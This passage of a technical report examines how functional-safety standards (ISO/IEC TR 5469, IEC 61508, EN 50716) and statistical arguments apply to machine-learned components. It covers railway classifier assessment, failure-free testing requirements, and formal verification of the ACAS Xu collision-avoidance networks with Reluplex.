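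If a weight is −0.3 and should have been −0.2, the library will still multiply correctly, but the blade may keep turning. No requirement for the library concerns hands. The trained model is therefore in class II or class III, depending on whether its developers can find adequate methods for the properties that do. A manufacturer's claim that the network runs on certified software may be true, but it doesn't cover the trained model, which determines whether the blade stops.

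The committee would allow developers to treat a learned model as class I, rather than a higher class, if engineers can analyse and verify what it has learned. For example, a learning algorithm might find from a plant's records that a vessel becomes dangerous when its pressure exceeds 3 bar plus 0.1 bar for every degree above a certain temperature. An engineer can compare this rule with the physics of the vessel, correct it and write it down as a requirement. In theory, a neural network could also be treated as class I if somebody could explain its behaviour completely.

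### What goes wrong without a specification

Clause 9.2 of TR 5469 lists five problems with verifying and validating learned components, starting with the "non-existence of an a priori specification". The choice of training data and loss function takes the place of a specification. A loss function is the formula that turns a network's errors into the number that training is meant to reduce.

Suppose the blade manufacturer's formula counts w points for every missed hand and one point for every false alarm, and training seeks the lowest total. On the same images, one version of the network misses ten hands and raises no false alarms, while another misses one hand and raises fifty false alarms. If w is 1, they score 10 and 51, so training favours the first. If w is 10, they score 100 and 60, so training favours the second. The value of w determines how much risk to operators the manufacturer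 will accept to avoid stoppages. A conventional project would state this in a written safety requirement that an assessor could question, but here a programmer might have chosen w because it made training go more smoothly.

The rest of the requirements are only implicit in the training images, so nobody can trace the network's response to a black glove back to a particular requirement.

The remaining problems largely follow from this one. In conventional software, engineers address each hazard with one or more measures and usually keep these from interfering with one another, so they can test each separately. If a network fails to detect gloved hands, the measure might be to train it on 500 more images of gloves. This training can change every weight, including those that helped to detect bare hands. Morikawa and Matsubara concluded that developers must revalidate the whole system after any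 retraining.

Test coverage is also less informative for a neural network. Testers of conventional software design some tests from the requirements and others from the structure of the code. Requirements and code partly correspond, since a requirement about speeds above a limit usually leads to a branch in the code for those speeds, so a gap in one set of tests can reveal a gap in the other. Testers lose this check with a network because it has no branch for a case such as gloves.

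The network's answers can also seem random, even though it always gives the same answer to the same image. Changes too small for a person to see may alter the answer. Someone can make such changes deliberately, but camera noise or a hardware fault may occasionally have the same effect.

Finally, a network that was good enough on delivery may become dangerous when the world around it changes. In data drift, the inputs change, for example when the factory installs new lamps. In concept drift, the right answer changes, although the inputs may look the same. If the manufacturer makes the blade faster, a hand at a previously safe distance may now be too close, but the network will keep applying the old distance. Retraining can correct either kind of drift, but it means revalidating everything again.

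### What developers can do for class II

For class II components, TR 5469 suggests using the hazard analysis to design the data. Developers should have data for every dangerous scenario the analysis identified, and their test data should cover all reasonable variations of each one. The data should be plentiful and varied enough to represent the states the system can be in. The network's outputs should also be stable across inputs that a person would regard as the same situation.

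Complete coverage soon becomes impractical. Suppose five factors affect whether the camera can see a hand: the lighting, the glove, the hand's position, the background and dirt on the lens. If each has four possible values, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Pair-wise coverage, a method from conventional software testing, requires only that each pair of values from different factors occur together at least once, which sixteen well-chosen situations can achieve. But those sixteen include only a quarter of the possible combinations of three values, and may well leave out a black glove in dim light behind a dirty lens. An annex of the technical report therefore suggests stricter coverage for more severe risks. The annex grades such measures for low, middle and high requirements but does not link these grades to SILs.

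For high requirements, the annex suggests some formal analysis of robustness, including calculation of the maximum safe radius, which is the largest change to an input that is certain to leave the network's answer the same. With one image of a gloved hand, a tool might prove that the network will still detect the hand if no pixel's brightness changes by more than 2 percent. The proof has a precise specification and covers more images than anyone could test. It does not cover the same hand turned by ten degrees, which changes many pixels by far more. If the network's answer to the original image is wrong, the proof shows that its answer is also wrong for every image within the 2 percent limit.

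These methods make it harder to forget a known danger, but if the hazard analysis omits black gloves, the training and test data will omit them too, just as the proof for the speed limiter succeeded against a wrong contract.

### Annex A and the techniques of IEC 61508

Annex A of TR 5469 goes through the technique tables of IEC 61508-3 row by row and comments on how each technique applies to AI. The most useful distinction is between elements that do not depend on the application, such as the arithmetic library, and elements that do, such as the trained model:

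| Technique | Library | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box and performance tests | Applicable | Applicable |
| Control of software versions | Applicable | Applicable |
| Coding standards | Applicable | Very difficult |
| Static analysis, which examines code without running it | Applicable | Less informative |
| Full structural coverage | Applicable | Possible for the code, but less informative |

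The techniques that still apply to learned components treat the component as a closed box or govern the work around it. Testers can measure the network's response time, and managers can record which version is on which machine, without knowing what any weight means. Probabilistic testing also applies, provided that developers define the target probability and a systematic set of test data. A separate component can also monitor the learned one. Techniques that depend on a person reading the program mostly fail.

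Some techniques need a new unit of measurement. IEC 61508 limits the size of software modules so that people can understand them. Even a large network may take only a few lines of code, so Annex A proposes counting neurons, connections or layers instead.

Many rows contain only the comment that a technique also applies to AI, and some of these comments are too optimistic if they refer to trained models. One example is equivalence class testing, in which testers divide the inputs into groups that the software should treat alike and try a few from each. For the speed limiter, 300 can represent every speed above 250 because the same line of code handles them all. Morikawa and Matsubara argued that testers cannot apply this method to machine learning. They seem right as far as the usual reasoning goes, since a model that succeeds with one black glove may fail with the next. Testers can still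 use the groups to organise their data. Part of the disagreement may come from the annex's scope, because an introductory note limits it to class I elements, yet many of its comments are about models that would be in class II or III.

At least one comment in Annex A is too pessimistic. It rejects stateless design, in which software keeps no memory from one input to the next, as inappropriate for AI. But a frozen network that examines each camera image separately is stateless, and this makes it easier to analyse.

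The annex concludes that some formal proof is possible, but that it is "hardly possible for the whole AI application". It attributes this to the size of the executable code, because formal analysis can handle only portions of it. This explanation is incomplete, since Airbus also proved its software in portions, one function at a time, and the code that runs a network may be simpler than flight software. The number of neurons and connections is a more plausible obstacle, as the annex's own advice on module size suggests. A tool that could analyse a network of any size would still need a statement to prove, and clause 9.2 explains why there usually isn't one.

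### The third edition of IEC 61508

The new edition of IEC 61508 adopts the three classes under the name "software technology classes". In the 2025 draft of Part 1, the standard applies unchanged to class I software, and to class II software with additional requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. It does not apply to class III software.

According to a note, the SIL concept can also apply to the hardware that runs software of any class. This is reasonable, because a processor's parts wear out at the same rate whatever it calculates. But it could mislead buyers if a vendor ran a class III network on a processor certified as suitable for SIL 3 functions and advertised the certificate, which would not cover any of the network's decisions.

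The draft of Part 3, on software, is less clear. It states that the standard applies to class I, then names classes II and III without a verb, so the sentence could include or exclude them. The public summary of the final text of Part 1 mentions a clarification about artificial intelligence in the scope but does not mention class III. The status of class III therefore depends, for now, on the draft of Part 1.

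The rows on AI for fault correction and on dynamic reconfiguration were under review when TR 5469 appeared. National committees voted on the drafts of Parts 3 and 4 in spring 2025, and IEC registered the final draft of Part 3 on 1 June 2026. Voting on Parts 1 and 3 had closed by 13 November, when IEC still listed the new edition as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until then, the 2010 edition remains in force.

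Other changes will affect the parts of an AI system that developers can specify. The final text of Part 3 clarifies the requirements on formal methods and refers to IEC TS 61508-3-2, which introduced assurance points. The blade manufacturer could use these points for the arithmetic library. A new annex sets requirements for software tools that developers use before a system goes into operation, which matters for AI at levels B1 and B2. The draft of Part 4 distinguishes direct verification, in which people check a tool's output without relying on another tool, from indirect verification, in which they rely on one. If a language model writes a brake function and a proof tool checks it, the verification is indirect, and the developers need good grounds for trusting the proof tool.

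ISO/IEC TS 22440, on which the treatment of class II depends, is also unfinished. BSI describes it as the work of a joint group from the ISO/IEC committee on artificial intelligence and the IEC committee on functional safety. It began as a single document. On 6 May 2024, the committees registered three parts in its place:

| Part | Content | Known progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements | Registered in May 2024 and still a project in May 2026 |
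| 2 | Guidance | Registered in May 2024 |
| 3 | Examples of application | Comments on the committee draft closed on 11 April 2026 |

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* gives the date for Part 3. *Artificial intelligence*, an entry by the German standards institute DIN, describes Part 1 as a document to use together with existing functional safety standards. If the new edition of IEC 61508 keeps the draft's wording and appears first, it will cover class II on condition that developers also meet requirements that are still unpublished.

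### Whether class II is well defined

Even once those requirements exist, the definition of class II will leave room for disagreement. Developers place a component in class II by identifying additional methods that make it safe enough, but no standard yet lists which methods count. One team might choose class II on the strength of its careful data collection and pair-wise testing. An assessor who regards these as inadequate could place the same network in class III, and both would be applying the definitions correctly. The two worked examples in TR 5469, a car's camera network and a warehouse robot's, both end up in class II, and neither sets a numerical performance requirement for the network.

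A defender of the scheme could reply that a class determines only which evidence developers must provide, and that the assessor still has to judge whether that evidence is sufficient. SILs work the same way, since a SIL 3 requirement does not imply that anyone has met it. The reply is convincing for the boundary between class I and class II, because it is useful to know that the arithmetic library needs only the usual evidence and that the trained model needs more, even if nobody has yet decided how much more.

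The classification works less well at the boundary between class II and class III. By definition, the additional methods for class II must "achieve the necessary risk reduction", so nobody can assign the class without first judging whether the methods are sufficient. The necessary risk reduction depends on the SIL. Suppose the best available methods can show that a rarely needed learned function fails on no more than one demand in 50. This is within the SIL 1 band, so for a SIL 1 function the network could be in class II. A SIL 3 function may fail on at most one demand in 1,000, so the same network with the same evidence would be in class III.

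A component's class also depends on the methods available. Morikawa and Matsubara rated four techniques for explaining a model's behaviour on whether they could help with specifying requirements, checking the model against them, inspecting its internals and managing the quality of the learning process. They found none of the four fully adequate for any of these activities. Better techniques may have appeared since 2020, and such advances can move a component from class III to class II. A certificate that mentions class II is therefore of little use to a buyer unless it also names the methods the assessor accepted and the highest SIL they support.

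## Railway assessors who count a classifier's errors as random failures

The classes of TR 5469 don't specify how an assessor should decide whether a learned component is good enough for a given SIL. One approach is to treat its errors as a rate and compare that rate with the SIL's failure band. Jens Braband of Siemens Mobility, which makes trains and signalling, and Hendrik Schäbe of the certification body TÜV Rheinland proposed this for AI in general (*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, 2020). They count a model's wrong answers toward the same limit as hardware failures.

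### A share of the failure budget

Braband and Schäbe first treat the system as a black box to set its SIL. A wrong output does the same damage whether a relay, a program or a network produced it, so the usual hazard analysis still works. They think a nursing robot that carries patients would surely need a SIL, while an assistance system would normally not need one if a person can always override it.

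The assessor then has to examine the model itself. Braband and Schäbe regard most machine learning as very elaborate curve fitting, so they start with what could go wrong if a safety decision depended on a straight line through data points. In 1973, the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed four data sets that give practically the same line and summary statistics. The line describes only one of them well. In the other three, the points follow a curve, an outlier tilts the line, or a single distant point determines its slope. An assessor who saw only the statistics would accept all four. Braband and Schäbe conclude that the type of model must suit the problem, the training data must represent real use, and developers must be able to detect outliers and justify their loss function.

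For neural networks, Braband and Schäbe find some reassurance in a theorem that a network with one layer of neurons between input and output can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, if the layer is large enough. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training on a finite set of examples will find them. The developers also have to argue that a continuous function can separate the classes, and Braband and Schäbe accept that this argument depends on the application.

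Some errors will remain, so part of the permitted failure probability has to be allocated to the model. Braband and Schäbe divide the 0.1 allowed for a low-demand SIL 1 function between the hardware and the algorithm, at 0.05 each.

### The left/right classifier

Their worked example is a classifier that receives one number and answers "left" or "right". Imagine that the number comes from a sensor on a set of points, the movable rails that send a train one way or the other. When the points lie left, the readings follow a normal distribution with mean m_L and standard deviation σ_L. When they lie right, the mean is m_R and the standard deviation σ_R. The classifier answers "left" for any reading up to a threshold z, and "right" above it. It can make two errors:

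α = 1 − Φ((z − m_L)/σ_L), the probability of answering "right" when the points lie left

β = Φ((z − m_R)/σ_R), the probability of answering "left" when the points lie right

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed value is below its mean plus x standard deviations. If another train is standing on the left-hand track, α is the dangerous error, while β only causes a delay. With means of 0 and 4, standard deviations of 1 and a threshold of 1.96, α is 0.025 and β is about 0.02.

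In practice, the developers don't know the means and standard deviations and have to estimate them from sample readings. Braband and Schäbe therefore replace each estimate with a pessimistic bound, and allow a probability γ that the true value is even worse. Two estimates affect α, so the budget becomes:

0.05 = α + 2γ, for example with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125

If 100 readings with the points lying left have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the pessimistic values are about 0.23 and 1.19. To keep α at 0.025, the developers must raise the threshold to 0.23 + 1.96 × 1.19 ≈ 2.56. This raises β from 2 to 7 percent, even if they know the values for "right" exactly, so the railway pays for the small sample with delayed trains. With 10,000 readings, a threshold of 2.01 would do. (The prose of the paper uses the upper bound for m_L, as here. The printed formula has the lower bound, which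 would make the classifier look safer than it is.)

At SIL 4 the entire budget is 0.0001. Dividing it in the same proportions leaves 0.000025 for α, so the threshold has to be more than four standard deviations above the mean even if the developers know every parameter exactly. A sample of 100 readings will almost certainly contain nothing that far out, so the developers can't use it to check whether the normal curve still holds there, and the calculation depends almost entirely on assuming that it does.

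Braband and Schäbe called the example academic because they assumed that they knew the true model. They ended with a challenge that drops this assumption: given points in two dimensions that belong to two classes, find conditions that can be checked in practice and that would allow a safety argument for a classifier. Each point has only two numbers, while a camera image has millions. Braband and Schäbe reasoned that if nobody can meet the challenge in two dimensions, at least some kinds of AI are unusable in safety functions.

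### Whether a fixed network can fail at random

A frozen network always gives the same output for the same image. Under IEC 61508 that makes its errors systematic, so an engineer might object to counting them in a budget for random failures. CLEARSY (2026), a French railway safety company, similarly argues that systematic errors remain possible in a trained model because nobody knows by design which algorithm it applies.

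*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) explains why a systematic fault can still have a probability. It assigns each possible input a 1 if the program's output is correct and a 0 if it isn't. The fault is systematic because this value never changes for a given input. But inputs arrive in an unpredictable order, so the ones and zeros do too, just as a blind draw from an urn is random even though each ball's colour is fixed. If one in 1,000 of the inputs that occur in use causes a failure, the program fails with probability 0.001.

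Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, reached a similar result later that year. If a program contains many rare, independent faults and a stable environment triggers them at random, failures occur at a nearly constant rate. Their examples include the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. One fault appeared only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds, so the failures looked random to an outsider. This account is better than their 2020 paper's, which attributes the failures to random behaviour of the software itself.

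The objection does not rule out measuring a network's errors, but it is a good reason not to treat them like hardware failures in other calculations. A second relay of the same type makes a system much safer because the two seldom break in the same hour, but a second copy of a network does not help because it misses the same person in the same image as the first.

A network's failure probability also depends on where it is used. For example, a network might always miss people at the mouth of a west-facing tunnel in the evening sun. If such encounters are one in 1,000 of all encounters nationwide, the network may look adequate for SIL 3, but on a line with such a tunnel they might be one in 20. Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2024), in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems*, warn that average performance can hide rare situations in which a function consistently does badly. Their work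 was motivated by a proposed driverless light railway in Berlin.

The urn argument also applies to conventional software. Ladkin and Littlewood find it odd that IEC sets a reliability target for a safety function but never requires developers to demonstrate that the function's software meets the resulting target. They believe this should be routine, but know of very few cases in which anyone has done it adequately.

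### How much failure-free testing a claim needs

If a component fails on each demand with probability p, and the demands are independent, it will get through n demands without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that p is below some limit, a tester needs so many successes that a component at the limit would have had at most a 5 percent chance of producing them:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p for small p

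For continuous operation with a rate of λ dangerous failures an hour, the same reasoning gives 3/λ hours. At 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Using the upper edge of each SIL band as the limit, as Ladkin and Littlewood do, the requirements are:

| Level | Failure-free demands, 95% | Failure-free demands, 99% | Failure-free hours, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 30 | 46 | 3 × 10⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 300 | 460 | 3 × 10⁶ |
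| SIL 3 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 3 × 10⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 3 × 10⁸ |

These figures spend the whole budget on the component. If the hardware takes half, as in the left/right example, they double.

Testers can realistically reach the figures in the low-demand column if they can trigger the function on a bench. The figures in the hourly column are much harder to reach. A single train running continuously would need 34,000 years to accumulate 3 × 10⁸ hours, and a fleet of 1,000 trains running twelve hours a day would need 68 years. If one failure occurs, testing can continue, but the factor rises from 3 to about 4.7.

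Braband and Schäbe give different figures in 2020: 3 × 10⁶ hours for SIL 1 and 3 × 10⁸ for SIL 4. The SIL 1 figure is ten times the 300,000 hours in the table and in their 2015 paper. *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, a blog post by an engineer at the chip maker Analog Devices, offers a likely explanation. IEC's table for software with a long service history uses the lower edge of each band, so SIL 2 requires 30 million hours instead of 3 million. The post suggests that this may be deliberate caution, or may allow for the component being only one part of a safety function. The lower edge gives 3 × 10⁶ hours for SIL 1 but 3 × 10⁹ for SIL 4, so Braband and Schäbe seem to have used the lower edge for SIL 1 and the upper edge for SIL 4. They found that developers can rarely accumulate so many hours, and concluded that the assessor has to analyse the model itself.

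### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The factor of 3 is valid only if the test cases come from real use, the failures are independent, the model stays the same, and somebody can reliably tell right answers from wrong ones. All four conditions are hard to meet with a learned component.

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the inputs in future use must have exactly the same distribution as the test inputs. Schäbe and Braband use the first Ariane 5 rocket, which failed in 1996 with software taken from Ariane 4, to show how a change of surroundings can invalidate a good record. Ariane 5 accelerated much faster horizontally, and a value the developers had thought physically limited became too large for the program to convert. For a neural network that processes camera images, the change could be a new railway line, a new headlamp or a winter with more snow than the last.

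Independence is the condition that video testers can most easily break without noticing. A camera that takes 30 frames a second collects 3,000 frames in 100 seconds, and a tester who counted each frame as an independent demand could claim SIL 3 from that footage alone.

Suppose instead that the 3,000 frames come from ten approaches to a person on the track, with 300 frames each. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical. In the extreme case, a network that detects the person in one frame of an approach detects them in all of it, so the 3,000 frames contain only ten independent demands. Solving (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.26. The tester can claim only that the network misses fewer than 26 percent of people, which is not enough for SIL 1. If the correlation between frames of the same approach is 0.5, a standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of frames by 1 + 299 × 0.5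 = 150.5. The frames then count as about 20 independent demands, and the upper limit on the miss rate is roughly 14 percent.

The tester should therefore count encounters, but real encounters with people on the track are rare. Staging them with dummies or in a simulator can produce enough, but they may not represent real operation, because somebody has to guess how often people crouch, wear dark clothes or stand behind a signal post.

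Keeping the model unchanged is simple in principle but unattractive to developers who want to correct its known mistakes. According to Schäbe and Braband, a component with a corrected fault is usually a different component, so its earlier hours no longer count. A developer who retrains a network every few months would have to start the count again each time.

The last condition is easy to meet for a storage tank, which either overfills or doesn't. For a neural network that detects people in camera images, the output is usually checked against marks a person made on those images. If that person and the network both overlook a track worker half hidden by a mast, the test counts as a success. If the marks leave out one worker in 1,000, they can't support a claim that the network misses fewer than one in 10,000. Staged tests are better here because the testers know where they put the dummies.

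### Very low failure rates

Two papers from 1993 argued that such difficulties are not specific to one project. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a typical aerospace requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. Even with 10,000 copies on test at once, testers would expect to wait 114 years for one failure. Butler and Finelli also considered correcting faults during the test and extrapolating the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

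Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, in which an observer updates a prior belief as evidence arrives. An observer with no useful prior belief who has seen a program run for t hours without failure should give it only an even chance of running for another t hours without failure. A claim of 10⁹ hours therefore needs 10⁹ hours of failure-free testing.

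They applied similar reasoning to development methods. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable product in all n of its past projects, and the observer had no prior opinion of it, the probability that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the next still has a one in twelve chance of failing. This is awkward for IEC 61508, which lets developers claim a SIL 4 target largely because they followed the right steps. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC also highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating SIL 4 software, even though it recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

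In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) studied driverless freight trains. From the available performance data, they concluded that a single learned channel can't achieve the hazard rates for SIL 3. Redundancy seems to offer a solution, and they proposed two different channels with a voter that reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does. The channels must fail independently, and the designers require a statistical test of this.

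Littlewood and Strigini explain that even separately developed versions are unlikely to fail independently, because some inputs are harder than others. For example, two obstacle detectors might each miss one obstacle in 1,000 in clear weather and one in ten in fog, with fog on 10 percent of occasions. Each would miss 1.09 percent overall. If their failures were independent, both would miss the same obstacle with probability 0.0109² ≈ 0.00012. The actual probability is 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.1² ≈ 0.001, more than eight times as high, even though neither detector influences the other.

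A statistical test could expose a dependence as strong as this one. It could not rule out a weak dependence that matters at SIL 4, because the tester would have to wait for joint failures that should almost never happen. Butler and Finelli argued that experiments on programs can refute independence but can't establish it for systems of very high reliability. In an experiment they cite, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict.

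### What prior confidence can add

Littlewood and Strigini left one option open, which is to start with strong and justified prior beliefs. Few assessors could defend a full prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only part of the prior and assumes the worst about the rest. Ladkin and Littlewood cite work of this kind, which combines test results with evidence that a program has no faults.

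Suppose that an assessor is 90 percent sure, perhaps because of a proof, that a simple shutdown program has no dangerous faults. Call this probability θ. The remaining 10 percent could lie anywhere, so the assessor places it at the failure probability q that makes the forecast as bad as possible. After n demands without failure, the probability that the next one fails is:

(1 − θ)q(1 − q)ⁿ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ)

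The worst value of q is an intermediate one, because a large q would probably have shown up in the tests and a tiny q would do little harm. For n = 3,000, the worst value is about 1 in 2,900, and the formula gives 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. Without the prior confidence, the forecast would be 1/(n + 2), or about 3.3 × 10⁻⁴. The 90 percent prior confidence therefore lowers the forecast probability of failure by a factor of about 25 without any more testing.

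For a pedestrian detector that is wrong on 1 percent of its test images, θ is zero. The formula then reduces to q, which the pessimistic assessor can set as high as 1, so the tests support no claim. If the assessor instead starts out 90 percent sure that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁴, the worst-case forecast can never fall below 10⁻⁴, however long the tests run, and the 90 percent itself needs evidence. The method helps most with software that is simple or can be proved correct, which an assessor could already handle.

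### Railway standards and practice in 2026

European railway software now follows EN 50716, which the standards body CENELEC published as *Railway Applications* (2023) to replace EN 50128. In Table A.3, on software architecture, CENELEC makes no recommendation for or against artificial intelligence and machine learning in software of Basic Integrity, the grade below SIL 1. The engineering company Critical Software, in *AI in Railway Software*, interprets the table as prohibiting them at every SIL.

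A draft amendment to CENELEC's *Railway Applications*, circulated in April 2026, makes that interpretation doubtful. It says that if developers used machine learning for a function with a SIL, they would have to develop the conventional parts, such as the training algorithm, under the existing rules, and add further measures, which it doesn't specify, for the training process and the trained software. CENELEC isn't confident that anyone can solve four challenges with existing techniques or those under development: making the training data complete and accurate enough, verifying the trained software, validating that it has learned the correct function, and coping with adversarial attacks and missing causality.

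CENELEC wants training data to include enough cases to make it "sufficiently unlikely" that an unrepresented situation will occur. This is a statistical requirement, as Braband and Schäbe would expect, but CENELEC gives no number. The amendment introduces no new technical requirements. Its main practical effect is to clarify that Table A.3 covers functions that run on the railway and doesn't apply directly to support tools, so a developer may use a language model to draft test cases under the rules for tools. Comments closed on 26 June 2026, and publication is listed for April 2027.

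Railway practice is as cautious as the standard. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), of the train manufacturer Alstom, write in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that railways currently use AI only where safety doesn't depend on it, for instance to predict when track equipment will need maintenance. They note that the typical target for a model is 80 to 99 percent accuracy, far short of the SIL bands. At ten images a second, 99 percent accuracy means 360 wrong answers an hour, whereas SIL 4 permits one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. The comparison is rough, since a train need not brake because of a single image and not every wrong answer is dangerous, but the two rates differ by ten orders of magnitude, which is more than any plausible correction could account for.

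The Alstom engineers want research on robustness, explainability and the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work. A 2025 German specification, DIN DKE SPEC 99004, describes how to define and maintain such a domain for railways. In the engineers' example of a system that inspects welds, the domain limits image brightness, rotation to 30 degrees either way and displacement to 5 mm. These limits help with the first condition of the test arithmetic, because a system can detect when it has left them, but they don't fix how often each situation occurs within them. A train could stay inside its domain all year and still encounter evening sun at a tunnel mouth fifty times as often as it did in the test.

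## The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which had a specification

ACAS Xu is a system that tells an unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. The neural networks in an early prototype were meant to replace an existing table of advisories, so engineers had the answers they wanted before training began. Railway assessors resort to statistics because nobody can write down the right answer for every image a train's camera might record. Since 2017, researchers have used the ACAS Xu networks to find out how much anyone can prove about a neural network.

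### A table compressed into 45 networks

Large airliners carry a system called TCAS that warns the crew of an imminent collision. ACAS X is a newer family of such systems, and ACAS Xu is its version for unmanned aircraft. Its developers modelled encounters between two aircraft as a mathematical decision problem that balances the risk of collision against needless alerts. The solution is a table that gives an advisory for each combination of sensor readings. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the table takes up more than 2 GB, which is a concern for certified avionics hardware. The developers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 MB.

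Seven quantities determine the advisory: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing, its heading relative to the unmanned aircraft, the speeds of both, the time until they are no longer vertically separated, and the previous advisory. The developers allowed nine values for the time and five for the previous advisory, and trained one network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network therefore takes the other five quantities as inputs. It outputs five scores, for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak turn to either side at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn to either side at 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has six layers of 50 neurons between its inputs and outputs, and about 13,000 adjustable values.

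Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) argued in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* that a specification for learned software has to cover the data and the learning process as well as the code. For ACAS Xu, the table supplied both the data and the specification. Its inputs are also physical quantities, so an engineer can write a requirement about them in one line. According to the introduction to TR 5469 (Bureau of Indian Standards edition), developers can demonstrate that a model is compatible with functional safety requirements if a known scientific relationship links its inputs to its outputs, but this is hard otherwise. The ACAS Xu table is only as good as the model of aircraft behaviour behind it, so it does not establish what is safe, and an assessor would have to examine that model separately.

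### How a tool proves a property of a network

A property consists of bounds on the inputs and a condition on the outputs. For example, if the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead and approaching fast, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. A verification tool searches for an input within the bounds that violates the condition. Finding one disproves the property, and showing that none exists proves it.

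The search is difficult because each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and then applies a function called ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. If we knew which sums were positive, the network would reduce to linear equations, which computers solve quickly. But 300 neurons allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations of positive and negative sums, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast for every network.

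A network with two neurons is enough to show how tools avoid trying every combination. It resembles one that Katz and colleagues used, and turns a signed offset x into a distance y:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose that x lies between −1 and 1 and that the property is y ≤ 1. The simplest tool calculates with ranges. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the tool bounds y between 0 and 2, which is too loose to prove the property. As with x − x in the Dassault example, the tool ignores how two values are related, in this case that h₁ and h₂ can't both be large.

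A case split recovers the bound y ≤ 1. If x is at least 0, then h₁ = x and h₂ = 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ = −x, so y = −x, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the proof is complete. The tool had to split only the first neuron, because this determined the second as well.

Linear bounds can avoid even that split. Between −1 and 1, the graph of max(0, x) never rises above the straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), and the mirror image of this line bounds the other neuron:

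h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2

h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

The fastest current tools pass linear bounds of this kind through the network layer by layer and split neurons only where the bounds are too loose.

Reluplex, the tool that Katz and colleagues built, is an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values can satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. It starts from a guess and repairs it. To test the claim that y is always below 0.5, Reluplex looks for an input that makes y at least 0.5, starting with every value at 0. It raises y to 0.5, which requires h₁ = 0.5, which in turn requires x = 0.5. The sum entering the second neuron is then −0.5, so h₂ = 0. Every constraint now holds, so x = 0.5 is a counterexample to the claim. Reluplex splits a neuron only after repairing it five times. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about a tenth of the neurons was often enough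 to determine all the others.

### What Reluplex proved and refuted

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties and checked them on the networks to which each applied:

| | Situation and required output | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 |
| 2 | The same: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 |
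| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 | 8 |
| 4 | Intruder ahead, moving away but slower: not "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 | 3 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | Proved for 1 | 5 |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | Proved for 1 | 50 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | Timed out on 1 | – |
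| 8 | Large vertical separation after a weak left: "clear of conflict" or weak left | False for 1 | 11 |
| 9 | Intruder near after a weak right: strong left | Proved for 1 | 28 |
| 10 | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | Proved for 1 | 6 |

The researchers responded to the two false properties in opposite ways. They blamed the network for the failure of property 8, where its advisory differed from the table's. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and retraining was meant to remove it. For property 2, they concluded that the behaviour was acceptable and the requirement too strict, because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory even when the intruder is far away. Both decisions may be right, but no tool could have made them. An assessor would want to know who decides such cases, since a team could also get a bad network approved by declaring its requirements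 too strict.

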